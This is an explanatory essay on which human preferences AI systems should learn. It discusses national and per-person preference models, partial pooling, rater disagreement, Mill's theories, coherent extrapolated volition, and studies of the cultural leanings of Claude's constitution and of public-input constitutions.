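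The preferences are a language model's guesses, since no respondent saw any of these replies. Someone who disapproves of unofficial strikes in a survey might, after two accidents at work, want different advice from what the model guessed. The team read 50 of the comparisons and judged 98% faithful to the survey answers, though some details were wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The conversion largely preserved differences between countries. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the synthetic preferences, compared with 20% by guessing.

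The team then trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They gave each version 900 dilemmas, such as whether a company should pay equal or merit-based bonuses, and had GPT-5 Mini score the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The target was each country's scores in GLOBE, an older survey of middle managers. Training reduced the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant.

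These reductions are real, but the models did not become very specific to their countries. The error for India fell from 1.30 points to 0.94. The five countries' own profiles are only 0.49 apart on average, so the Indian model was still further from India's profile than two of these countries typically are from each other. The five trained models were just 0.09 apart, about 18% of the distance between the countries. The Indian model must have moved at least 0.36 points to reduce its error that much, so most of its movement was probably common to all five models. Training only on the preferred replies, without the rejected ones, preserved up to 30% of the distance between countries, so the training method accounts for part of the lost distance.

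### Asking people what is typical

*PLURAL* also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan through Prolific. Each saw ten dilemmas with replies from two models and said which reply was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Of these, 104 compared the national models with the original one. The estimated probability of choosing the national model was 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. The Brazilian model may have hardly improved, or the test, with 40 Brazilian evaluators, may have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

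The other 72 people compared the national models with models trained on Community Alignment data from the same country. In India they chose the *PLURAL* model with a probability of 0.62. In Brazil the figure was 0.52, close to an even split.

The test used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so it probably overstates how often users would notice a difference. The evaluators were also unrepresentative, since 52 of the 68 Indians were under 30 and 57 of the 75 Brazilians were men. The team asked about typical values partly because a young man can describe his country's customs even if he doesn't share them. But people may be wrong about their compatriots, as Terracciano and colleagues argued.

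The result also does not show that the evaluators wanted the replies they chose. The questionnaire asked separately which reply matched their own values, but the paper analyses only the answers about their country. One Japanese evaluator explained that Japan values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A national model that did well on this test would give that person a reply that didn't match their own values.

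### One model per person

A model for each person could in principle give everyone the reply they prefer. The main difficulty is getting enough data, since a new user has made no comparisons. The developer would also have to store or infer facts that people may not want a company to hold, such as whether they believe in God. And a record of someone's past choices may be a poor guide to what they prefer after a bereavement.

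Developers can use less data if they group people who make similar choices. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tested this on 388 Swiss rail travellers, who had each chosen between two routes nine times. Their method assumes that travellers agree on what makes a route fast, cheap or comfortable and differ only in how much weight they give to each. The model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices with one set of weights for everybody and 84.5% with three sets. About 262 travellers put comfort first, 88 put time first and 38 put cost first.

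The gain is modest, and part of it is automatic because the method assigns each traveller to the set of weights that best fits their choices. The make-up of the groups is more informative. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that cared most about time, compared with 9% of the whole sample, although the method wasn't given people's reasons for travelling. All the data came from one country, so a national model would have missed these differences. Some of them may not be lasting differences between people, since the same person might pay for speed on Monday and look for a cheap ticket on Saturday.

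### Partial pooling

A developer doesn't have to choose between ignoring countries and treating them as unrelated. Partial pooling estimates each country's average as a blend of what its own raters said and the average across all countries. In the simplest version, the weight on the country's own average is

t / (t + s/n)

where t is the variance between countries, s is the variance within them and n is the number of raters from that country. The term s/n is the typical squared error of an average from n randomly chosen raters. If it is large compared with t, a country that looks unusual may just have an unusual handful of raters, so the estimate stays close to the overall average.

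When differences between countries account for 10% of the variation, t is 0.1 and s is 0.9. The weight on a country's own average is then 0.5 with 9 raters and 0.9 with 81. Suppose positive scores favour the spiritual reply, the overall average is 0, and one country's raters average 0.6. The estimate for that country is 0.30 with 9 raters and 0.54 with 81. With 9 raters, the country's own average and the overall average have the same expected squared error, and blending them halves it.

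A developer can train a reward model with one set of scores shared by all countries plus an adjustment for each country, and penalize large adjustments. Countries with little data then stay near the shared scores.

The formula can get the preferences of small, distinctive populations wrong. If a country's true average is 0.2 and the overall average is −0.3, an estimate from 9 raters will on average be −0.05, which favours the wrong reply. The overall average also depends on which countries the developer included. If a country is added to a mostly Western dataset, its estimate will move towards Western preferences, even if data from its neighbours would have been a better guide. The formula also accounts only for chance variation, so it gives 81 software engineers a weight of 0.9 whether or not they resemble the rest of their country.

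Like Mill's theory, partial pooling has a common part that circumstances modify. But in partial pooling this part is just an average over the countries sampled, and the formula does not identify what causes the average or the adjustments to it. A universalist and a believer in national character could both use the formula and still disagree about why t is as large as it is.

### Groups within countries

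Country may also be the wrong way to group raters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. Country made no significant difference to any of these ratings, while gender, political views, ethnicity and age each made a difference to at least one.

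The paper reports that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, meaning that their odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower. If half of the women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, which would turn 50% into 59%. Of the 70 such comparisons in the analysis, seven were significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The United States and Germany are fairly similar, so comparing them reveals little about whether nationality would matter between Germany and India.

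Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time and had GPT-4o-mini score the output. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about 5 points higher in models trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, and from White rather than Black participants. The group that supplies the ratings therefore has a small effect on the model.

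How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating of each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. A five-point scale also worked 22% better than a yes-or-no version of the same ratings. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that majority voting throws away. The gain from keeping every rating could instead come from having more data, since each reply had about three raters. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping them all, which supports their view that the gradations matter.

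The experiment measured success by how toxic GPT-4o-mini judged the output to be. A model can become less toxic by that standard without reflecting the views of people who disagreed with the majority about what counts as toxic, so the experiment doesn't show that minorities got what they wanted.

### National models and stereotypes

A national model treats each user as a typical citizen. Critics can object that this turns a weak statistical tendency into a rule. *PLURAL*'s data, for example, reproduce whatever respondents said, including that men should have more right to a job than women. A model trained to represent a country where that view is common might tell a woman to give up a job for a man's sake, regardless of her own views. *PLURAL* acknowledges that the line between representation and stereotyping is unclear.

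Their evaluation can't show where that line is, because stereotyped replies would also do well in it. Asked about a family reunion, the original model suggested a recurring date and the Indian model suggested a WhatsApp group, which one evaluator called "quintessentially Indian". The WhatsApp suggestion may be accurate and useful, but a model that put WhatsApp and grandmothers into every reply might also seem typical to evaluators.

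National models could also make their own predictions come true. If chatbots in one country keep advising people to defer to their families and chatbots in another keep advising them to please themselves, the advice becomes one of the things that shape people's character. A later survey might then find larger differences between the countries than the developers started with.

But refusing to build national models doesn't avoid the problem. When country A supplies 75% of the data, the pooled model predicts that everyone in B has the preferences of a typical citizen of A. B's own national average would be a better guess, and users are less likely to notice the error because the model isn't labelled as A's.

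The objection is much stronger against a model that always uses the national average than against one that starts with it and learns from the user. Suppose half of the within-country variance of 0.9 comes from lasting differences between people and half from noise in single choices. The partial pooling formula then gives a person's own record a weight of 0.5 after one relevant choice and 0.9 after nine, leaving only 0.1 for the national average. A plain statement from the user can count for more than any number of choices. If a user in B mentions that she doesn't believe in God, the chatbot has little reason to rely on the fact that 80% of people in her country would choose the spiritual reply.

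## Which preferences an AI system should learn

A chatbot that predicted every user's preferences perfectly would still need a way to decide which ones to satisfy, because people sometimes want to hurt others or limit their choices. Developers need a standard for judging preferences, and they cannot get it from whether populations agree or disagree.

Programming a car to hit a homeless man and spare an executive would be prejudiced even if every population on earth shared the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing people of high status. An unusual preference can also be justified. The Yali are reluctant to sacrifice one man to save five, and they have good reason to be, because their society has blood feuds.

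Inferring what is right purely from facts about what people do or want is known as the naturalistic fallacy. Kim and colleagues consider avoiding this fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences. They reject this premise because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery. A developer can remove such behaviour from the training data, but then the developer's own principles determine what the machine learns, and those principles need to be justified.

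Many researchers have skipped the question of which preferences an AI system should learn. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane, Kay and Shrishak examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed and her co-authors warn that this substitution can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options.

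Choices can still be useful evidence. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept them as information about people's values, but not as what an AI system should aim to satisfy. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories. Their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy it, but they don't tell us much about whether a company should offer it, because nobody asked the users to consider the effect on the writers.

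According to *Justice After Identity* (2026), alignment requires a procedure for evaluating preferences and distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. One model it offers is reflective equilibrium, a method developed by the American philosopher John Rawls. A person compares general principles with judgments about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Someone who believes that cars should follow majority preference, but is appalled by the homeless man's death, has to give up either the principle or the judgment. Two careful people may end up with different principles, but each can see what the other would have to give up.

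### Mill's experienced judges

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they are morally obliged to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Mill discounted the opinion of a contented fool who thinks Socrates has missed out, because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

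As a rule for weighting preference data, this would ignore raters who know only one of the options. Suppose 100 bereaved raters judge the replies to the grief message:

| What has comforted them in the past | Raters | Choose the spiritual reply |
|---|---|---|
| Secular words only | 60 | 6 |
| Religious words only | 30 | 27 |
| Both | 10 | 7 |

Only 40 of the 100 judges choose the spiritual reply, but 7 of the 10 experienced ones do, so Mill's rule reverses the majority's choice. But ten judges are too few to rely on. Even if experienced people in the wider population were evenly divided, about 17% of random samples of ten would include at least seven who choose the spiritual reply.

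A second problem would remain even with more judges. Many people who know both kinds of comfort have lost or found a faith, so they had some reason to be dissatisfied with what they knew before. A woman who left the church remembers being consoled by prayer, but it may no longer console her. Mill faced a similar difficulty with people who give up poetry for idleness. He replied that the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily without use, and that these people could no longer enjoy the better pleasure. That may be true of some of them, but anyone could use the same argument to disqualify a judge whose answer they dislike. The test is more convincing when judges compare, say, two explanations of a medical treatment, because people who have had the treatment know what each explanation left out.

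Mill also had in mind a preference so strong that the judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower one. Millgram compares this to alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same. Ordinary comparisons do not test for a preference this strong. A rater who picks an honest reply over a friendlier one might change her mind if the other reply were friendlier still.

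Mill wanted to show that people would still need liberty and security after utilitarians had improved the world, so he needed his judges' verdict to hold in future societies. But the judges had lived only in the world as it was. As Millgram points out, this makes their verdict an empirical law by Mill's own definition, so nobody can rely on it in new conditions unless psychology explains why the judges prefer what they do. Some later interpreters supply this explanation with Rawls's principle that people enjoy using their abilities more as the activity becomes more complex. Millgram objects that Rawls introduces the principle as a platitude instead of arguing for it. Mill himself hoped that the laws of association would explain the verdict, but he never wrote the science of character that might have shown how.

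Developers have the same problem. Most people who have received both religious and secular comfort got it from relatives, friends or clergy, and which of the two they prefer may be different when the comfort comes from a chatbot.

Even a reliable verdict from Mill's judges would cover only part of what an AI system needs to learn. Mill told the judges to set aside moral obligation, so they can establish what is good for a person, but not what anyone may do to other people to provide that good.

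### Preferences formed under subordination

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill gave a reason to distrust some preferences even when most members of a group share them. His opponents said that women accepted their position willingly. Mill replied that thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and that nobody could know how many more would have if they had not learned to think such ambitions improper for a woman. He also argued that men wanted willing obedience from women and had used the whole force of education to get it. Girls learned from early childhood that a good woman submits to others, and almost everything they might want in life depended on pleasing a man. Mill therefore called women's supposed nature "an eminently artificial thing".

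The philosopher Iason Gabriel raises a more general version of this problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than others. They ask for less because they have come to expect less. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that feminist and critical race scholars have similar doubts about preferences about work, care, risk and obedience. Preference data cannot settle these doubts, because it records the same choice for a woman who considered a career and rejected it as for one who never imagined having one.

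Discounting preferences because they come from upbringing invites paternalism. Anybody who dislikes what a woman wants can say that she was only brought up to want it. A secular developer could use this argument to dismiss a devout woman's choice of the spiritual reply. Mill himself defended British rule in India on the assumption that Indians could not yet judge what was good for them. Upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, including the developer's, so its influence alone cannot be enough reason to discount a preference.

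Mill's own remedy for women was less paternalistic. He wanted law and custom to stop closing occupations to them, without anyone overruling their choices. If women really preferred running a household, he argued, they would go on doing so without being forced. On this approach, a preference deserves more trust if it persists when people have real alternatives. Mill did not apply this consistently. He thought a married woman would generally do best to manage the household while her husband earned the income, although no generation of women had yet chosen under the conditions he demanded.

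Mill also thought that power spoils the preferences of those who hold it. A boy who grows up believing that he is superior to every woman, however foolish he is, will expect deference for the rest of his life. Developers who distrust women's ratings of replies that recommend obedience have as much reason to distrust men's ratings of them.

Developers can limit the danger of paternalism by treating preferences used as evidence about a group differently from a person's own requests. They may refuse to conclude from ratings collected in a very unequal society that women in general want to obey their husbands. But if a woman asks a chatbot for help in leaving her job, it can point out what she would lose in pay and pension and then help her. How it describes the pension may affect her decision. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they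 read how many patients survive than when they read how many die, though the figures were equivalent. But the woman still makes the decision herself, which she would not if the chatbot refused to help.

### What people would want if they knew more

Several proposals give a general answer to what an AI system should learn when people's preferences are mistaken or conflict. In 2004 the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He illustrated the difference between what people choose and what they want with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky extended this from a single missing fact to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where these improved wishes converge.

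Convergence in this sense differs from a majority vote because it also takes into account how strong and clear preferences are. Yudkowsky said that a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to approve one. He aimed partly to leave room for moral progress, since an AI that simply learned the values of ancient Greece would have kept enforcing slavery.

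The proposal offers a different way to look for universal values. Two populations that choose the spiritual reply 80% and 30% of the time might agree if everyone understood bereavement, religion and chatbots better, or they might disagree more. Gabriel observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that giving people more information does little about cruel or self-destructive preferences. On David Hume's view of reason, a perfectly informed and rational person can have any aim. A man who enjoys humiliating others may use what he learns to do it better. A Christian and an atheist will also each tend to expect that anyone who knew enough would agree with them, and nobody can find out who is right because nobody can observe what people would want if they knew more.

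Yudkowsky proposes that the AI do nothing where people's wishes fail to converge, so that they remain free to work out their disagreements. This restraint is an important safeguard for a system with power over the whole world, but it is less useful to a chatbot, which has to reply to the grieving user. Inaction also leaves existing injustices in place.

Developers could test a modest version of the idea. Some PRISM participants who asked factual questions chose the reply with the most errors. A developer could show half of the raters a fact-check before they choose. If those raters agreed more across countries than the other half did, that would be some evidence of convergence, though only on matters that a fact-check can settle.

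### Evolved values as a starting point

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look to biology for common values. They informally divide human values into three parts: values that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. An AI system could begin with a rough model of the mammalian part, which includes attachment to others, playfulness, anxiety and grief, and then refine it by observing people. With a better starting point, the system might need fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

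They also suspect that people from different cultures sometimes ask for conflicting things even though their underlying values are compatible. Suppose one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. If the first wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, both would be happy with Thai. Similarly, the religious and the secular mourner might both want to feel that they are not alone, and the same reply might help both. Tooby and Cosmides's argument that complex mental mechanisms are nearly universal gives some reason to expect such common ground.

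However, natural selection favours whatever helped ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it is good. Sarma and Hay's list of mammalian drives includes anger and territoriality, and an inherited suspicion of strangers would be a poor guide for a chatbot used by strangers around the world. The restaurant example is also unusually easy. If one brother wants prayers at their mother's funeral and the other wants none, there may be no option that suits both.

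Sarma and Hay claim only that an AI system could start from mammalian values, not that these are the same as human values. A defender could add that evolved values settle some questions, such as whether a machine should kill everyone, and leave others for each society to decide. People also evolved the ability to reflect on their impulses, for example when they crave sugar but decide to eat less of it. These are good replies, but they still rely on reflection to determine which evolved impulses to keep. Biology may help a system understand what people want, but the system still needs a standard for judging those wants.

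### Learning a community's norms

A system could learn the norms of the community it serves instead of looking for values that all humans share. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* gives a practical reason for this. Shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate and stabilise their relationships, so a system that follows those beliefs is less likely to disrupt the arrangements people live by. It would also be less likely to help with malicious plans, because most communities condemn such plans even if individuals want to carry them out.

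The method works best for conventions. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Keeping left would have worked just as well, as long as everyone did it. Something similar may be true of how formally to address an older stranger. Researchers have also used the onion-soup game to show that agents can learn different sharing habits from different groups.

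But the same wheelchair might have learned to jostle people if its designers had trained it on a crowded New York street. They avoided this by training it on well-behaved pedestrians, which required a judgment about what good behaviour is. If a community values members of a minority less, a car that learns the community's preferences will also give them less weight. The Moral Machine's designers left race out of their dilemmas. Kim and colleagues argue that this was itself an ethical choice, and that it made the results reflect less accurately what people in each region prefer.

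Defenders of local norms can reply that communities also contain people who criticise those norms, and that a system should learn from the critics too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the raters whom a harm would affect most. If most raters do not notice that a joke relies on an antisemitic stereotype, the majority will rate it harmless, but Jewish raters are more likely to notice. Weighting raters this way resembles Mill's preference for experienced judges, and it is a sensible way to collect ratings of harm. But it departs from the proposal to follow local norms, because the developer now protects a minority even when the community's majority would not.

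### Principles that people with different values can accept

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel looks for a way to choose principles for AI that is fair to people with different but reasonable beliefs. He does not think developers should search for the true moral theory and install it in machines. People might already agree on some principles, such as basic human rights, even if they give different reasons for them. They could also vote, or ask which principles they would choose if they did not know their position in society, a thought experiment that Rawls called the veil of ignorance.

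Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this approach to the separate roles that AI systems play. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should follow standards of good assistance negotiated by the people it affects. These people do not need to agree on how to rank every outcome. For example, a believer and an atheist could both accept that a chatbot should not assume a user's faith but should respect one the user has stated.

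However, fair procedures can give different answers. Suppose 80% of users want the spiritual reply, a user who gets the wrong reply loses 3 units of comfort, and a user who is asked about their religious beliefs loses 1. If the chatbot sends everyone the spiritual reply, the average loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, but the worst-off users lose 3. If it asks first, everyone loses 1. The economist John Harsanyi thought that someone behind the veil should aim for the best average result, which here means sending the spiritual reply. Rawls gave priority to the worst-off, which here means asking. If users lost 10 units from the wrong reply, the average loss from sending everyone the spiritual reply would rise to 2, and both approaches would favour asking.

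Some people may not accept any compromise. A believer who thinks it a duty to offer God's comfort to every mourner will see a rule against assuming faith as a victory for the other side. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies:

- An AI system can follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated, even if they never have.
- Where a system hardly affects anyone except its user, people can simply use different systems.
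- Where a system could seriously harm others, everyone has an incentive to agree at least on minimal safety standards.
- Agreeing on norms is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, so a system that maximises total satisfaction would face worse disputes.

The first reply has the same weakness as coherent extrapolated volition, since somebody has to work out what people would accept. The second is much better, and it works well for the grief message. A devout user's chatbot can mention God without harming the atheist next door. The third depends on the people at risk having some bargaining power. A wife who depends on her husband for money may accept terms that she would reject if she could leave him, so Mill's doubt about her preferences also applies to her agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that agreements must be fair and that this will take political change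 as well as better algorithms.

Even so, this proposal depends less than the others on what human nature turns out to be. People can agree on a rule for handling religious differences without knowing whether those differences come from biology, upbringing or thought.

### Writing the principles down

Developers can also give an AI system principles directly, instead of relying on it to infer them from ratings. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a written list of principles. A model also does some of the raters' work by choosing which of two replies fits a principle better, and those choices become training data.

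Anyone can read the principles and object to them, which is harder to do with a hundred thousand clicks. But a model still has to interpret the words. Claude's constitution included a principle about respecting freedom of thought, conscience and religion. For the grief message, that principle might favour either the secular reply, which assumes nothing about the user's beliefs, or the spiritual one, which affirms them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* warns that as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and model judges, they may close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems.

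The choice of principles may also give a system a cultural leaning. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested this by putting 55 questions from the World Values Survey to Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in 2025. He chose questions on which countries disagree, about topics such as homosexuality, religion, gender roles and military rule. He asked each question five times and compared the answers with national data from 90 countries. In a second test, he asked Claude for advice on 55 matching dilemmas, including one about a father from a traditional family whose son has just said he is gay.

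Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with average answers in Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those in Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). The United States ranked fourteenth, at 0.77. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's answers were outside the range of the 90 national averages. For example, it rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the national averages ranged from 1.12 to 9.02.

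Pourdavood's conclusion that Claude holds positions no human population holds is true of averages, but it makes Claude sound stranger than it is. Where Claude answered 10, a great many people would too. Some questions had only two answers, such as whether the respondent would object to having drug addicts as neighbours. These answers were coded as 1 and 2, and the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so any one person's answer would also have been outside the range. On a broader measure of self-expression values, Claude scored 1.88, close to Denmark's 1.87.

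Claude gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions. Pourdavood suggests that written principles may produce this consistency because they tell a model to choose, for instance, the *least* discriminatory reply, which pushes its answers to the end of the scale. Ratings from a population would still reflect at least some of its disagreements.

Claude's advice hardly changed when the user began with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries. The average shift was about 0.11 standard deviations, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. Where researchers could compare the advice with national opinion, it changed in only a quarter of cases, and 60% of those changes were towards the views of the country named. In only 3.5% of its replies did Claude tell users that the answer depended on their culture or personal values.

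This may be a strength or a weakness. A father in Egypt can hear the average Egyptian view of homosexuality from his neighbours, so he does not need a chatbot to repeat it. He may need to know about legal and physical dangers that his son would not face in Sweden. The study scored only the moral position implied by the advice, so it would count a reply that added a warning about the police as unchanged. Users also convey very little about their values by naming a country.

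The study also does not show that the constitution caused any of these results. Claude also learned from a lot of English text and from human feedback, and Pourdavood acknowledges that he cannot separate these influences. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave very similar answers, but Anthropic had trained it in much the same way, so its answers do not isolate the constitution's effect. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on different constitutions, with everything else the same, and compare their answers.

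### Asking the public

Anthropic tried something close to this in 2023, when it worked with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project to write a constitution from public suggestions. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's through Polis, an online platform for finding agreement in large groups. According to Pourdavood, the model trained on this constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The exercise shows that public input is practical, but all the participants came from one country.

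Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. The organisers could then look for principles that were popular in every group, by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

| Principle | First group | Second group | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer religious comfort to anyone who is grieving | 95% | 45% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Ask about people's beliefs before mentioning God | 68% | 68% | 68% | 0.46 |

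A simple vote would select the first principle, although most of the second group rejects it. Multiplying selects the second, which a majority of both groups supports. This is one way to find principles that people with different values can accept. The result depends on who takes part, though. If nearly all the participants are secular, the software may never identify religious people as a group.

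In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank replies to questions that involve contested values. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they did not.

A thousand people spread evenly over 90 countries would be about 11 per country, too few to represent any of them. A larger sample would help with that, but it would not give participants more authority. In both exercises, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so participants could say a principle was wrong but could not require the company to change it.
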